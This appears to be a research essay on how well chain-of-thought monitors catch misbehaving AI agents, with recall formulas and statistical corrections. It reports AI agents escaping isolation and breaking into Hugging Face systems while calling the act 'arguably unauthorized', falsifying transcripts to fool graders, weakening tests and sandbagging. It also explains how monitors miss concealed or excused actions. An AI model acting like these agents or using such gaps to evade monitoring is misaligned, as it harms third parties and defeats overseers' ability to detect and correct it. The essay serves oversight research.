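| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The early figures are the best scores from the first 300 steps, so chance variation inflates them somewhat. The value of instruction-following data, which teaches a model to meet explicit requirements in a prompt, is clearer. Xiong and colleagues took models already trained on the other three kinds of data and trained them on instruction following for 600 more steps. The peak score rose from 0.542 to 0.639 for Qwen and from 0.420 to 0.566 for the distilled model.

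Models that became better at their tasks did not reliably become easier to monitor. On some kinds of question, performance and monitorability were negatively correlated. Training on problems of medium difficulty improved monitorability, but training on very hard problems produced almost no gain. Allowing longer reasoning during training sometimes improved performance but reduced the gain in monitorability.

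Much of this improvement may not apply to bad actions. Xiong and colleagues linked it to less varied responses and greater attention to the prompt, and found no sign that the answer had come to depend more on the reasoning. A model that attends more to its prompt is more likely to mention a hint there, but the prompt may contain nothing about a shortcut that the model discovers on its own. One of their tests did involve misconduct. It checked whether a monitor could detect sandbagging, and training Qwen on science alone made its sandbagging considerably harder to detect.

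A gain may also depend on the scoring formula, as it did when Fu and colleagues trained a model on logic puzzles.

Bakker and Anwar describe a more direct approach, in which an extra stage of training rewards a model when its chain of thought helps predict its output. The reward requires no monitor and no labels of good and bad behaviour. This avoids the problem with penalising bad intentions, because a model that cheats gains nothing by describing an honest repair, which would make its output harder to predict.

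The method improved monitorability in all three of the tested models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor after earlier training. One had learned to compress its reasoning, one had learned to evade a monitor, and one had been trained further on synthetic documents. In models without this problem, the method also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from the reasoning. Testing whether it narrows the outcome gap would require comparing the improvement for unsafe responses with the improvement for similar safe ones.

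### How well models can control what they write

A model might also deliberately leave out incriminating reasoning, if it could control its chain of thought well enough. OpenAI calls this ability CoT controllability. To measure it, OpenAI tells models how to reason, such as using only lowercase letters or without mentioning a word closely connected with the subject, and calculates the share of traces that comply.

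OpenAI's March 2026 announcement, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, reports results for 13 models on more than 13,000 such tasks, with frontier models scoring between 0.1% and 15.4%. The paper behind it, *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied only 5% of the time with instructions such as reasoning about genetics without the word "chromosome". Models often noticed in their reasoning that they were breaking the instructions but kept breaking them.

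Models had somewhat more control over their written reasoning when they were larger or when OpenAI had told them about monitoring. Longer reasoning and reinforcement learning both reduced that control. Reinforcement learning cut the control score of OLMo-3-7B, a small open model trained on mathematics, to less than a tenth of its original value.

These results make deliberate concealment look difficult, but the tasks differ from concealment in what the model has to leave out. It is hard to discuss inheritance without mentioning chromosomes, whereas an agent could describe an edit to a test in full and omit only the reason for it. OpenAI acknowledges that an ideal test would use models that really pursue bad aims. It also warns that low controllability doesn't guarantee monitorability, because direct pressure on the reasoning could still degrade it. In the Google accident, training changed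 what the model wrote without any instruction to conceal anything.

Training against the reasoning might also increase a model's general control over it. In a comment on Chen, McCarthy and colleagues' *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought*, a co-author offers this as one hypothesis for why Claude Sonnet 3.7 had more control than later Claude models. The other hypothesis is that the later models had more reinforcement learning. Some models may have more control than the March results imply. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control than any current model, which nobody knew at its release because the test did not yet exist.

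In November, OpenAI published a second study that weakens the reassuring part of the first. It found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can each increase controllability. The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other. The March result came from reinforcement learning on mathematics alone, in a 7-billion-parameter model, while developers train frontier models on a much wider range of tasks. Some of those tasks may reward a model for following detailed instructions about how to write. If so, the instruction-following data that made reasoning more informative in the experiments by Xiong and colleagues could also make that reasoning easier for a model to control.

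The November study combines controllability with a second measure, how much a model can do without a chain of thought. Both are imperfect proxies for monitorability, and neither distinguishes harmless actions from bad ones. They describe what a model could hide but don't capture its tendency to hide things, which depends partly on the penalties and rewards in its training.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence that how much a model can do without a chain of thought is strongly correlated with how well its base model, the model before reinforcement learning, predicts text. The post calls on all frontier developers to publish this relationship for their own models, as OpenAI has done. Developers can stop grading the reasoning once they discover that they are doing it. They are much less likely to give up better base models,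 since these also make their products more capable.

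## How wrong can a monitor be if it is calibrated on harmless cases?

Developers know of few real cases of misconduct, so researchers often study monitoring on harmless behaviour. Bürger and colleagues describe their medical diagnoses as a proxy for complex misbehaviour, list this as a limitation, and note that Emmons's group used harmless tasks in the same way. A developer might use harmless cases to choose the score at which a monitor raises an alarm. This controls false alarms but leaves recall, the share of bad actions the monitor flags, unknown. The developer might also estimate recall from harmless cases, but the estimate can be far too high or far too low, depending on the outcome gap.

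### From disclosure to recall

A monitor can catch a bad action because the trace discloses it, or for some other reason when the trace does not. Let *r* be the disclosure rate for bad actions, *s* the chance of a flag when the trace discloses the action, and *f* the chance of a flag when it does not. Then

recall = *r* × *s* + (1 − *r*) × *f*

For the coding agent in the first section, *r* is 8/20, *s* is 7/8 and *f* is 2/12, which gives the 45% recall found there.

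Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has no known bad actions to test a monitor on. The developer plants harmless influences instead and finds that the model discloses 80% of them. The monitor flags 95% of the traces that disclose an influence and 0.1% of those that don't. The developer therefore predicts a recall on bad actions of 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.001, or 76%. But if the model discloses only 30% of its bad actions, the true recall is 0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.001, or 29%.

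If the model takes 1,000 bad actions, the monitor catches 286. A developer who estimated the total by dividing 286 by the predicted recall would get 376, and would believe that the monitor had missed 90 bad actions when it had missed 714. The table also shows the results with the two disclosure rates swapped.

| | Harmless 80%, bad 30% | Harmless 30%, bad 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted recall | 76% | 29% |
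| True recall | 29% | 76% |
| Caught, out of 1,000 bad actions | 286 | 760 |
| Developer's estimate of bad actions | 376 | about 2,660 |

In the reversed case, the developer would think the model misbehaved more than twice as often as it did, and might give up on a useful monitor.

Subtracting the true recall from the predicted one gives a simple expression for the error:

predicted recall − true recall = outcome gap × (*s* − *f*)

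Here the gap is 50 percentage points and *s* − *f* is 0.949, so the error is about 47 points. The gaps in Young's hint experiment were smaller, ranging from −29 to about +6 points depending on the judge. With this monitor, those gaps would put true recall anywhere from 28 points above the prediction to 5 points below it.

The factor *s* − *f* measures how much the monitor depends on disclosure. If the monitor also caught 60% of undisclosed bad actions from the actions alone, its predicted recall would be 88% and its true recall 70.5%. The error would be 17.5 points instead of 47. A monitor that flags nearly everything would have an even smaller error, but its alarms would be useless.

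An inflated recall also makes a lack of alarms look more reassuring than it is. Suppose the monitor raises no alarm for a month. If its recall were 76%, it would miss all of three separate bad actions only about 1.4% of the time, so the developer could be fairly confident that there had not been three. If its recall were 29%, it would miss all three about 36% of the time.

### What a threshold can guarantee

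Many monitors give each run a suspicion score and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold chosen by the developer. To limit false alarms to 1% of harmless runs, the developer can score 10,000 harmless runs and set the threshold so that only the top 100 exceed it. This procedure doesn't use the scores of bad actions, so recall could be anywhere from zero to 100% at the same 1% false positive rate.

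*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) shows how much recall can vary when the false positive rate is fixed. It tests monitors that screen users' requests by reading either the text or the model's activations, so it does not test CoT monitoring. Karne set seven monitors to flag 1% of the same 10,000 ordinary requests. At those thresholds, the monitors flagged between 15% and 59% of a set of harmful requests, and between 76% and 99% when the same requests stated their aims more bluntly. All seven also caught a smaller share of the requests that the model would answer, where a monitor is most needed, than of those it would refuse anyway.

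If the harmless cases change, a threshold doesn't guarantee the false positive rate either. Karne retrained one monitor on harmful requests in several styles and reset its threshold to flag 1% of the ordinary requests. The monitor then flagged 16% of harmless requests written in an indirect style, compared with less than 1% of the same requests in their original wording. Including harmless requests in all the styles during training reduced the 16% to about 1%. Similarly, a threshold set on routine bug fixes might cause many false alarms when a coding agent starts security work, because honest reasoning about security mentions attacks.

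Even the phrase "a 1% false positive rate" can describe different thresholds. *Did you lie?* (2026), a study of lie detectors that read a model's activations, reports an attempt to reproduce an earlier detector. The published method averages the scores of all tokens in each response and sets a threshold that 1% of honest responses would exceed, but the earlier researchers' code set a threshold that 1% of individual tokens would exceed. The attempt matched the published performance only when it followed the code. The earlier researchers had warned that small design changes, such as reading a different layer of the model, could change recall greatly.

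### Monitors that miss what the model discloses

The worked example assumed that *s* was 95% for harmless and bad cases alike, but monitors sometimes treat what a model has openly disclosed as acceptable. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined disclosure and monitoring together in *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models*. They gave six open-weight models questions in mathematics, science and ethics, each with one of eight cues that pointed to a wrong answer. One language model judged whether each response disclosed using the cue, and another acted as the monitor.

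In one case, a model wrote in its trace that it had relied on an answer in the question's metadata, but the monitor accepted this as reasonable and missed the influence. Yang and colleagues also argue that a monitor can catch a model that gives a false justification, which would raise *f*. Their example is less clear, because the model mentioned the cue in its reasoning but left it out of its final response.

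False alarms were a bigger problem. In another case, a model wrote that its own analysis gave B, that the metadata gave C, and that the metadata might be wrong. It answered B, and a monitor flagged the response for relying on the metadata. Judging from the reported rates, the main monitor flagged more than half of all Qwen3-14B's responses, although cues changed only about 20% to 27% of answers across the six models.

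Error rates also varied widely between monitors. Under the same test conditions, GPT-4o-mini raised the most false alarms but missed little, while GPT-5-nano raised few false alarms but missed more. A developer who switches monitors therefore has to measure *s* and *f* again, even if the monitored model hasn't changed.

The study's main measure of missed cases multiplies the share of answers that the cue changed by the share of all responses that the monitor did not flag, as if the two were independent. Suppose a cue changes 20 of 100 answers and the monitor flags 90 of the 100. The measure gives 0.20 × 0.10, or 2%. But the ten unflagged responses could all be among the 20 changed answers, for a recall of 50%, or none of them could be, for a recall of 100%. The reported averages of 1.2% to 3.6% therefore don't measure recall, the share of changed answers that the monitor caught. The individual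 cases are better evidence that monitors miss disclosed influences, although they don't show how often this happens.

Monitors can also fail when they have all the relevant information. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight models analyse code for security flaws. A jury of three OpenAI models then received the code, the reasoning, the model's answer and a reference answer, and had to classify each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect.

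The jury agreed with the human label 42% of the time for DeepSeek-14B, one of the three models, while calling every analysis correct would have scored 53%. Human reviewers judged 34 analyses across the three models to be incorrect, and the jury gave that label to only four of them. In one analysis that the jury accepted, the model claimed that null characters hidden in a piece of text would make a program reserve too little memory. This was wrong because the functions that measure and copy the text all stop at the same null character.

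The material did contain useful information, since a second human expert who saw only what the jury saw agreed moderately well with the original labels. The jury agreed only slightly with either person. It often chose "partially correct", so an overseer who reviewed everything not labelled "correct" would have caught more than four of the 34. But when Li and colleagues made the instructions stricter, the jury called almost no analysis correct. These analyses contained mistakes rather than misconduct, but a monitor needs the same ability to recognise a bad argument when a model tries to excuse a bad action.

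In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) prove that a chain of thought can help a monitor only if it carries information about the model's output, but that this information doesn't guarantee an improvement, because it may not concern the property being monitored. Even when the reasoning is relevant, a real monitor can perform worse than an ideal one for two reasons. It may have an information gap, where it can't tell from the reasoning what the model will output. It may also make an elicitation error, where it would misjudge the output even if it knew exactly what the output was.

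For example, a monitor has an information gap if it can't follow a coding agent's abbreviations. It makes an elicitation error if it understands that the agent will weaken a test but accepts a bad excuse for it. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation errors to be the larger problem with current models, which have little ability to hide messages in their reasoning. A developer could close the information gap by using the monitored model to predict its own output, but the elicitation error would remain.

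Harmless test cases may not reveal elicitation errors. A monitor only has to notice a professor's opinion in a trace, but when it reads about a weakened test, it also has to decide whether the edit was justified. So *s* may be lower for bad actions than for harmless influences, even when the model discloses both equally clearly.

### Averages that hide the worst cases

Recall can also differ between kinds of bad action. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent commits 900 clumsy acts, such as typing the expected result into a file, and 100 serious ones, such as disabling a security log. It discloses 80% of the clumsy acts and 10% of the serious ones. The overall disclosure rate is (720 + 10) ÷ 1,000, or 73%. With *s* and *f* as in the first example, the monitor catches 69% of all the bad acts but only about 10 of the 100 serious ones.

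The average disclosure rate also depends on the mix of clumsy and serious acts. If a later model committed 100 clumsy acts and 900 serious ones, and disclosed each kind as often as before, its overall rate would be only 17%.

Training a monitor can widen the gap between its miss rates for different kinds of misbehaviour. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models as monitors, using pairs of bad and harmless responses to the same tasks. The share of bad responses they missed ranged from below 10% to about 70%. The researchers then trained a small Qwen model to detect safety violations in code. Its miss rate for those violations fell from 59% to zero, with a false positive rate of 3%. But it missed 86% of the coding responses that exploited loopholes in a task. The average of the two miss rates, 43%, is a poor description of the monitor's performance on either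 kind of misbehaviour.

The same problem arises in conformal prediction, a statistical method that has a classifier give a set of possible answers instead of one. For a classifier that diagnoses skin images, the method guarantees that a chosen share of the sets, such as 90%, will contain the right diagnosis. It uses labelled examples to work out how inclusive the sets have to be. The guarantee applies to the average over all images. As *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out, the sets can systematically contain the right diagnosis less often than the target for one group and more often for another.

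*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) illustrates this with a population in which 95% of patients are white and 5% are black. The sets could contain the right diagnosis for 92% of white patients and only 62% of black patients, and still meet the 90% guarantee overall. The paper found a similar pattern in a real collection of skin images, where the sets met the guarantee overall and exceeded it for ordinary moles, but fell short of it for every other class, including melanoma.

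*Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (2023) describes one remedy, which is to split the labelled examples by class and run the procedure separately for each. A monitor has two classes, harmless and bad. Setting its threshold on harmless runs guarantees a limit on false alarms, but a guarantee about recall requires examples of bad runs.

In principle, setting a threshold does not take many bad examples. Suppose a developer has *n* bad runs and sets the monitor to flag any run that scores at least as high as the lowest of them. Another bad run from the same source is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the chance that it scores below all the others is at most 1/(*n* + 1). The expected recall is therefore at least *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 90% with nine bad runs, 99% with 99, and zero with none. But the false positive rate at that threshold could be very high,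 and the guarantee fails if future bad runs come from a different source.

### Easy patients and hard ones

A medical test's apparent accuracy can depend on which patients it is evaluated on. According to *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, Ransohoff and Feinstein first reported this problem in 1978. They observed that a test's sensitivity (recall) and specificity (the share of healthy people it correctly clears) can differ between groups of patients, for example with the severity of their disease. Researchers call this the spectrum effect. A test that looks good on severely ill patients may miss many mild cases.

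A laboratory study of police methods for recognising drug use found the same effect. For every drug given at different doses, officers were less accurate at identifying people who had taken the lower dose. Yet the study highlighted accuracy figures from doses three and six times the usual prescription, according to *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies*.

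The effect can be very large. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* cites an analysis of MRI scans for ruptured silicone breast implants, in which accuracy was 14 times higher in studies that included patients with symptoms. That figure presumably compares odds, not percentages of correct results.

Tuberculosis testing shows how the effect arises. People who go to a clinic with symptoms tend to carry more bacteria, which makes the disease easier to detect. *Whom tuberculosis tests detect and why it matters* warns that sensitivity may therefore fall substantially when health workers screen a whole community. A developer who uses a monitor to find the bad runs it will be tested on has a similar problem, because the runs the monitor misses never enter the test.

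According to *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016), a test developed where a disease is common typically has lower sensitivity and higher specificity when doctors use it where the disease is rare. Developers make a similar change of setting when they test a monitor on equal numbers of bad and harmless runs and then use it on ordinary work, where bad runs are rarer. The lower proportion of bad runs does not by itself change recall, but recall changes if the bad runs are also of a different kind, such as subtle shortcuts instead of the blatant cheating in the test set.

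A developer who has tested a monitor only on harmless influences can't assume that bad actions will be either harder or easier to detect. Researchers who have tried a medical test only on patients with severe disease are in a better position, because those patients at least have the disease, and the researchers can usually expect milder cases to be harder to detect.

Duzan and Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, found that a monitor's task can be easier when a model is told to conceal what influenced its decision, although that case seems harder. They gave seven reasoning models tasks such as choosing a flight, and added an irrelevant detail that changed some of the decisions. In one version, the user mentioned the detail in passing, for example that people had criticised an airline's labour practices. In the other, the model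 had instructions to act on the detail and conceal that it had done so.

A monitor that knew which detail to look for caught 60–94% of the changed decisions when the model was told to conceal the detail's influence, because those instructions appeared in the reasoning. When the detail was only mentioned in passing, the monitor's catch rate was 41 to 46 percentage points lower in two of the four kinds of task, 11 points lower in a third, and similar in the fourth. A developer who tested only one of these conditions would therefore often misjudge recall in the other, overestimating it for passing mentions or underestimating it for instructed concealment.

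Changes after testing can also make an estimate out of date. In one kind of task, system prompts meant to keep the models focused on relevant factors reduced detection of passing mentions from 16% to as little as 5%, although the mentions still influenced decisions. The developer might consider such a prompt a routine improvement and see no reason to retest the monitor.

### What the formula takes for granted

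The recall formula is exact if a developer measures *r*, *s* and *f* on the same set of bad actions. Errors come from using values from another source for any of the three.

In the worked example, *f* came from harmless runs. This can underestimate recall, because bad actions may look suspicious even when the reasoning doesn't disclose them. The coding agent's monitor flagged 5% of harmless runs but 17% (2 of 12) of the bad runs with unrevealing traces. If the developer had used 5% for *f*, the formula would have given a recall of 38% instead of 45%.

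A value of *s* measured on harmless cases can be too high or too low for bad actions. The true value may be lower if the model writes persuasive arguments that the actions are acceptable, as Howe and Carroll's trained models did. It may be higher if the model writes something as blatant as "Let's hack", which is harder to overlook than a passing reference to a professor.

The developer also has to use one definition of disclosure throughout. Young's two judges put the disclosure rate for a professor's opinion at 53.9% and 97.3% on the same traces. If the developer assumed *s* was 95% for both judges and ignored *f*, the formula would predict a recall of 51% with one judge and 92% with the other. But the choice of judge doesn't change how many runs the monitor flags. A stricter judge moves traces that briefly mention the professor into the undisclosed group, where the monitor may still flag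 them, so *f* rises. If the developer measured *s* and *f* separately for each judge, the formula would give the same recall for both.

Many traces also disclose only part of what matters, such as an edit to a test but not the reason for the edit. The developer can handle these by using more than two groups. To get the monitor's overall chance of flagging a bad action, the developer multiplies each group's share of the bad actions by the monitor's chance of flagging an action in that group, then adds the results.

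Multiplying averages from different kinds of action can also give the wrong recall. Suppose half of an agent's bad actions are clumsy and half are serious. The agent discloses 90% of the clumsy actions, and the monitor flags 95% of those it discloses. The agent discloses only 10% of the serious actions, and the monitor flags 50% of those it discloses. If the monitor never flags an undisclosed action, its recall is the average of 85.5% and 5%, or about 45%. Multiplying the average disclosure rate (50%) by the average flagging rate (72.5%) gives only 36%, because the average flagging rate weights both kinds equally, even though serious actions make up only a tenth of the disclosed cases.

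Finally, the formula gives the chance of catching a single action, while an agent may need several to do serious harm. With a recall of 29% per action, the monitor would catch at least one of five bad actions 81% of the time if its chances of catching each one were independent. But if the agent writes nothing about its plan throughout the run, or gives an excuse that the monitor accepts every time, the monitor is likely to miss all five, and the chance of catching any of them could be little better than 29%.

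## How can recall on bad actions be estimated when few are known?

A developer can measure recall directly only on bad actions that someone has already found, and the result depends on the search method. If investigators find bad actions by reading the chain of thought, they will mostly find the ones visible there, which are also the ones a CoT monitor is best at catching.

In the previous section's invented example, an agent disclosed 300 of its 1,000 bad actions, and the monitor's true recall was 29%. Suppose investigators read the agent's reasoning, find 200 of the disclosed actions and test the monitor on those. The monitor will flag about 190, so they will estimate its recall at 95%. Reading more of the reasoning won't correct the estimate, because the test will still leave out the 700 undisclosed actions.

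Medical researchers call this verification bias, a term that goes back to a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes. It arises when doctors give the definitive test for a disease mainly to patients who tested positive on a cheaper one. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* describes Begg and Greenes's correction. Patients are grouped by their result on the cheaper test, and those who also had the definitive test are used to estimate how common the disease is in each group as a whole.

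### Checking runs that raised no alarm

To apply the correction to a monitor, a developer has to investigate some runs that the monitor did not flag. Suppose the 1,000 bad actions are spread over 100,000 runs, at most one per run, and the monitor also flags 1% of the harmless runs. Staff investigate every flagged run and a random 5,000 of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 1,276 | 98,724 |
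| Runs investigated | 1,276 | 5,000 |
| Bad actions found | 286 | 36 |
| Estimated bad actions in all runs | 286 | 711 |

Staff can estimate recall by scaling up the misses they find in a sample of unflagged runs. They checked about one in 20 of these runs and found 36 bad actions the monitor had missed, which scales up to an estimated 711. The monitor caught 286, so its estimated recall is 286 out of 997, or 29%. Counting only the bad actions staff found would give 286 out of 322, or 89%.

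The correction fails if staff choose which unflagged runs to review for reasons left out of the calculation. A developer who reviews only the unflagged runs that customers complained about will probably find an unusually high share of bad ones, and applying that share to all unflagged runs will underestimate the monitor's recall.

The investigation must also let staff find bad actions that the reasoning doesn't mention. They could compare files before and after the run, test the agent's program on cases the agent wasn't given, or check network records. If they only reread the reasoning, they could find only the 15 disclosed actions that the monitor missed, and a sample of 5,000 would probably contain one or none of those. They would again conclude that recall was above 90%.

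Random checks take a lot of work when bad actions are rare. If the 98,724 unflagged runs contained only seven bad actions, staff who checked 5,000 of the runs would most likely find none. They can improve their chances of finding one by checking more of the runs that look risky for some other reason, such as runs where the agent changed security settings. They then have to record how likely each run was to be selected and give less weight to the kinds of runs they oversampled.

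### Using a second source of detection

A developer can avoid random checks if another method of detection finds bad actions independently of the monitor. Suppose the monitor catches 286 bad actions and alerts from network logs reveal 100, of which 29 are also among the monitor's 286. The monitor has caught 29% of the actions that the logs revealed. If it caught the same share of all bad actions, then

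estimated total = 286 × 100 ÷ 29 ≈ 986

This estimate is close to the true total of 1,000, even though the logs revealed only a tenth of the bad actions. Biologists use the same method to estimate the size of an animal population from how many tagged animals they catch again.

The estimate is too low if the monitor and the logs tend to catch the same bad actions. For example, an agent that copies a large database to an outside server may have to plan the transfer in writing and may also set off a network alert. With an overlap of 60 instead of 29, the estimated total is only 477, and the monitor's recall appears to be 60%. This would happen if the model had disclosed about 63 of the 100 actions in the logs, instead of the 30 we would expect if disclosure made no difference to what the logs caught. If the logs mostly reveal actions that the monitor misses, the estimate is too high. An overlap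 of 10, for instance, raises it to 2,860.

Even if the two channels are independent, an overlap of 29 out of 100 is a small sample, compatible with a recall of about 20% to 39% and a total of roughly 730 to 1,430 bad actions. With an overlap of 60, the channels have found 326 different bad actions between them, so the monitor's recall can't be higher than 286 out of 326, or 88%, whether or not the channels are independent.

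A developer can reduce the dependence between channels by making a separate estimate for each kind of bad action, because some kinds are easier for every channel to detect. This requires enough known cases of each kind.

### Logs and reasoning in the Hugging Face incident

Infrastructure logs are the most obvious second channel, and a recent incident prompted a dispute over whether they make CoT monitoring unnecessary. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their isolation during cybersecurity evaluations and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its CoT monitors were not running on those evaluations. A security alert about unusual credential use led to the discovery of the break-in on July 19, eight days after agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers.

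Chris Potts, a professor at Stanford, argues that CoT monitors would have provided "only low-precision, redundant signals" compared with monitoring the infrastructure. Low precision is plausible because the agents' task was to exploit software, so even an agent that stayed within its limits would have written a lot about attacks. There were also earlier signs outside the reasoning. On July 4, heavy traffic from the agents brought down an internal server they were using as a message board. Staff fixed the server without realising what the agents had been doing.

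OpenAI claims that the chain-of-thought monitoring system it had deployed by August would have paged its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. The reasoning it has published contains incriminating text. For example, one agent described its attack on Hugging Face with a leaked credential as "arguably unauthorized" and carried on.

OpenAI tested its monitors on an attack that it already understood, after using hindsight to improve their recall on the types of behaviour involved for its investigation. Success on this incident is therefore weak evidence of their recall on the next one. cep's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis by a European policy think tank, also objects that a monitor able to detect misconduct in a single run may not raise useful alerts across millions. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, ten million harmless runs would produce 10,000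 false alarms. A retrospective test is informative only if it uses a threshold that would have produced no more alarms than staff could have handled at the time.

Potts is right that an infrastructure alert exposed the agents at OpenAI, but it came too late to protect Hugging Face. A warning before the breach would have been valuable even if the logs later recorded the same events. We can't calculate the overlap between infrastructure alerts and CoT monitoring, because only the alerts were running. OpenAI now requires CoT monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in training or evaluations. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company is also installing more sensors on its machines and tripwires that use deception to expose intruders. If OpenAI records what each channel detects before staff combine the alerts, it could estimate how many bad actions both miss.

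Investigators also need records that the agents can't change. METR and Redwood Research examined the incident independently, relying mostly on about 1,300 transcripts. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) relays METR's finding that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The changes it found were all small, but METR couldn't rule out that it had missed more skillful ones. The agents seem to have been trying to fool automated graders rather than human reviewers, but an altered transcript may still mislead anyone who uses it to decide whether a run was bad.

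### What a small number of cases can show

A monitor that catches every known bad action may still miss many others. If its true miss rate is *q*, the chance that it catches all of *n* independent cases is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. With 30 cases and a miss rate of 9.5%, that chance is 5%. A perfect score on 30 cases therefore can't rule out a miss rate of nearly 10% at the usual 95% confidence level.

| Cases tested, all caught | Highest miss rate still plausible |
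|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives nearly the same answer, except in the smallest samples. A single miss in 30 cases raises the limit to about 15%.

OpenAI's best-known evidence for the recall of its internal coding agent monitor is that it flagged every interaction employees reported separately, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. The monitor covered tens of millions of runs in its first five months. Treating the employee reports as a second detection channel gives an estimated recall of 100%. But if employees had reported only ten interactions, a miss rate of 26% would still be plausible.

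The two channels are probably not independent either. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a report from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, points out that the result gives little information if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour.

The limits in the table also assume that each case is an independent test of the monitor. The agents in the Hugging Face incident read each other's messages and copied each other's methods. A monitor that recognised one of those methods would probably catch hundreds of the runs that used it, but would otherwise miss them all. The 1,300 transcripts may therefore give little more information about recall than a handful of independent cases would.

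### Where bad cases can come from

Real cases are scarce, so developers mostly test their monitors on staged ones. GovAI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both use synthetic attacks, which are transcripts constructed to contain the kind of harmful action a misaligned model might take. Researchers can produce these in large numbers and know which transcripts are bad without reading the reasoning.

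A staged case may be easier or harder to catch than a real one. *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (2026) finds that a monitor's measured miss rate depends heavily on how the evaluators generate the attacks. *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, a course text from the University of California, San Francisco, warns of a similar problem in medicine, called the spectrum effect. It can arise when studies recruit sick and healthy people separately, because the patients' conditions are often more clear-cut than they would be in a clinic. A researcher who writes a synthetic attack must make sure it counts as one, which may also make it unusually obvious. If the researcher instead instructs a model to misbehave, the instruction may appear in the model's reasoning, as it did in Duzan and Stickland's experiment.

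Models may also recognise a staged test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs that Opus 4.6 recognised some tests without mentioning it, so developers can't remove the affected runs just by searching the reasoning. Recognition could raise or lower measured recall. A model that believes its target is simulated may discuss an attack more openly than one it believes is real, which would make the monitor seem better than it is. But a model that expects someone to read its reasoning may write more cautiously, which would make the monitor seem worse. If the model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, the only bad runs will be those in which it didn't recognise the test. There will be fewer of them, but they may be closer to ordinary use.

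Another approach is to train a model to misbehave. AISI did this to study sandbagging, with one team creating the models and another comparing ten methods for detecting them. Researchers know what such a model has learned to do, but their training also affects how openly it writes. It will probably disclose a lot if its training examples include written plans, and little if they don't. Its disclosure rate therefore reflects their training choices more than how an ordinary model would behave.

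Models told or trained to act badly are better suited to measuring how often the monitor flags disclosed and undisclosed bad actions than to measuring the disclosure rate, which is the share of bad actions that the model's written reasoning reveals. Suppose the monitor flags 90% of disclosed bad actions and 10% of undisclosed ones. If the disclosure rate of the model in actual use is unknown, the monitor's recall could be anywhere between 10% and 90%. To narrow that range, a developer has to estimate the disclosure rate from bad actions that the model took without being told or trained to.

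Few researchers have access to records of real incidents, the only source of bad actions outside tests. The outside researchers who found honest solutions to OpenAI's "impossible" coding tasks have proposed a shared collection. Ideally, AI companies would release the many examples of harmful behaviour they have presumably accumulated. The researchers consider this unlikely, because the companies want to protect their intellectual property and have a commercial incentive not to publicise misconduct. The researchers suggest that users could instead submit runs they come across and label the harmful action in each. Someone would have to verify the submissions and make sure they covered enough different models and situations.

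A shared collection would allow much more realistic tests of monitors, but it would not remove verification bias. Users will mostly submit misconduct that they noticed, often because the model wrote about it. The collection would be more useful if each entry recorded how people discovered the action and whether anyone had read the reasoning first. Researchers could then measure recall separately on cases discovered through damaged files, logs or complaints. They would also need harmless runs from the same models and tasks to measure false alarms.

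Developers have begun to publish some incidents. *Alignment*, the web page of Anthropic's alignment team, lists an October 2026 report with examples of unintended actions by Claude in evaluations and internal use. Selected examples can show what kinds of misconduct occur, but estimating recall requires the cases the monitor missed as well as those it caught.

### When developers run out of test cases

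A shortage of bad behaviour has also affected tests of faithfulness. Anthropic used to assess its models' reasoning with hint experiments, which work only if the model sometimes follows the hint. Several of its later system cards reported that newer models hardly used the hints. One stated that "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

This was wrong. The July replication on thirty models showed that Claude models still followed hints. One hint that worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5 was a set of ten example questions with a black square beside each correct option, followed by a question with the square beside a wrong option. The model chose the marked option on 24% of the questions it would otherwise have answered differently. Fabien Roger, a researcher at Anthropic, had pointed out the mistake, and the replication's author expected the company to correct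 the system cards.

The correction means developers can still measure how often Claude models disclose a planted influence, though it doesn't give them a recall figure for misconduct. The correction is also a reason to be careful when a developer reports that a model no longer misbehaves enough to test, since the developer may have tried only the kinds of misbehaviour that training has reduced.

Outsiders currently have few ways to check such statements. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to publish measurements of how well it oversees its AI agents. It also plans to give independent evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. They could then draw their own random sample of unflagged runs, which would provide stronger evidence than a summary of the company's own tests.

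### Reading internal activity

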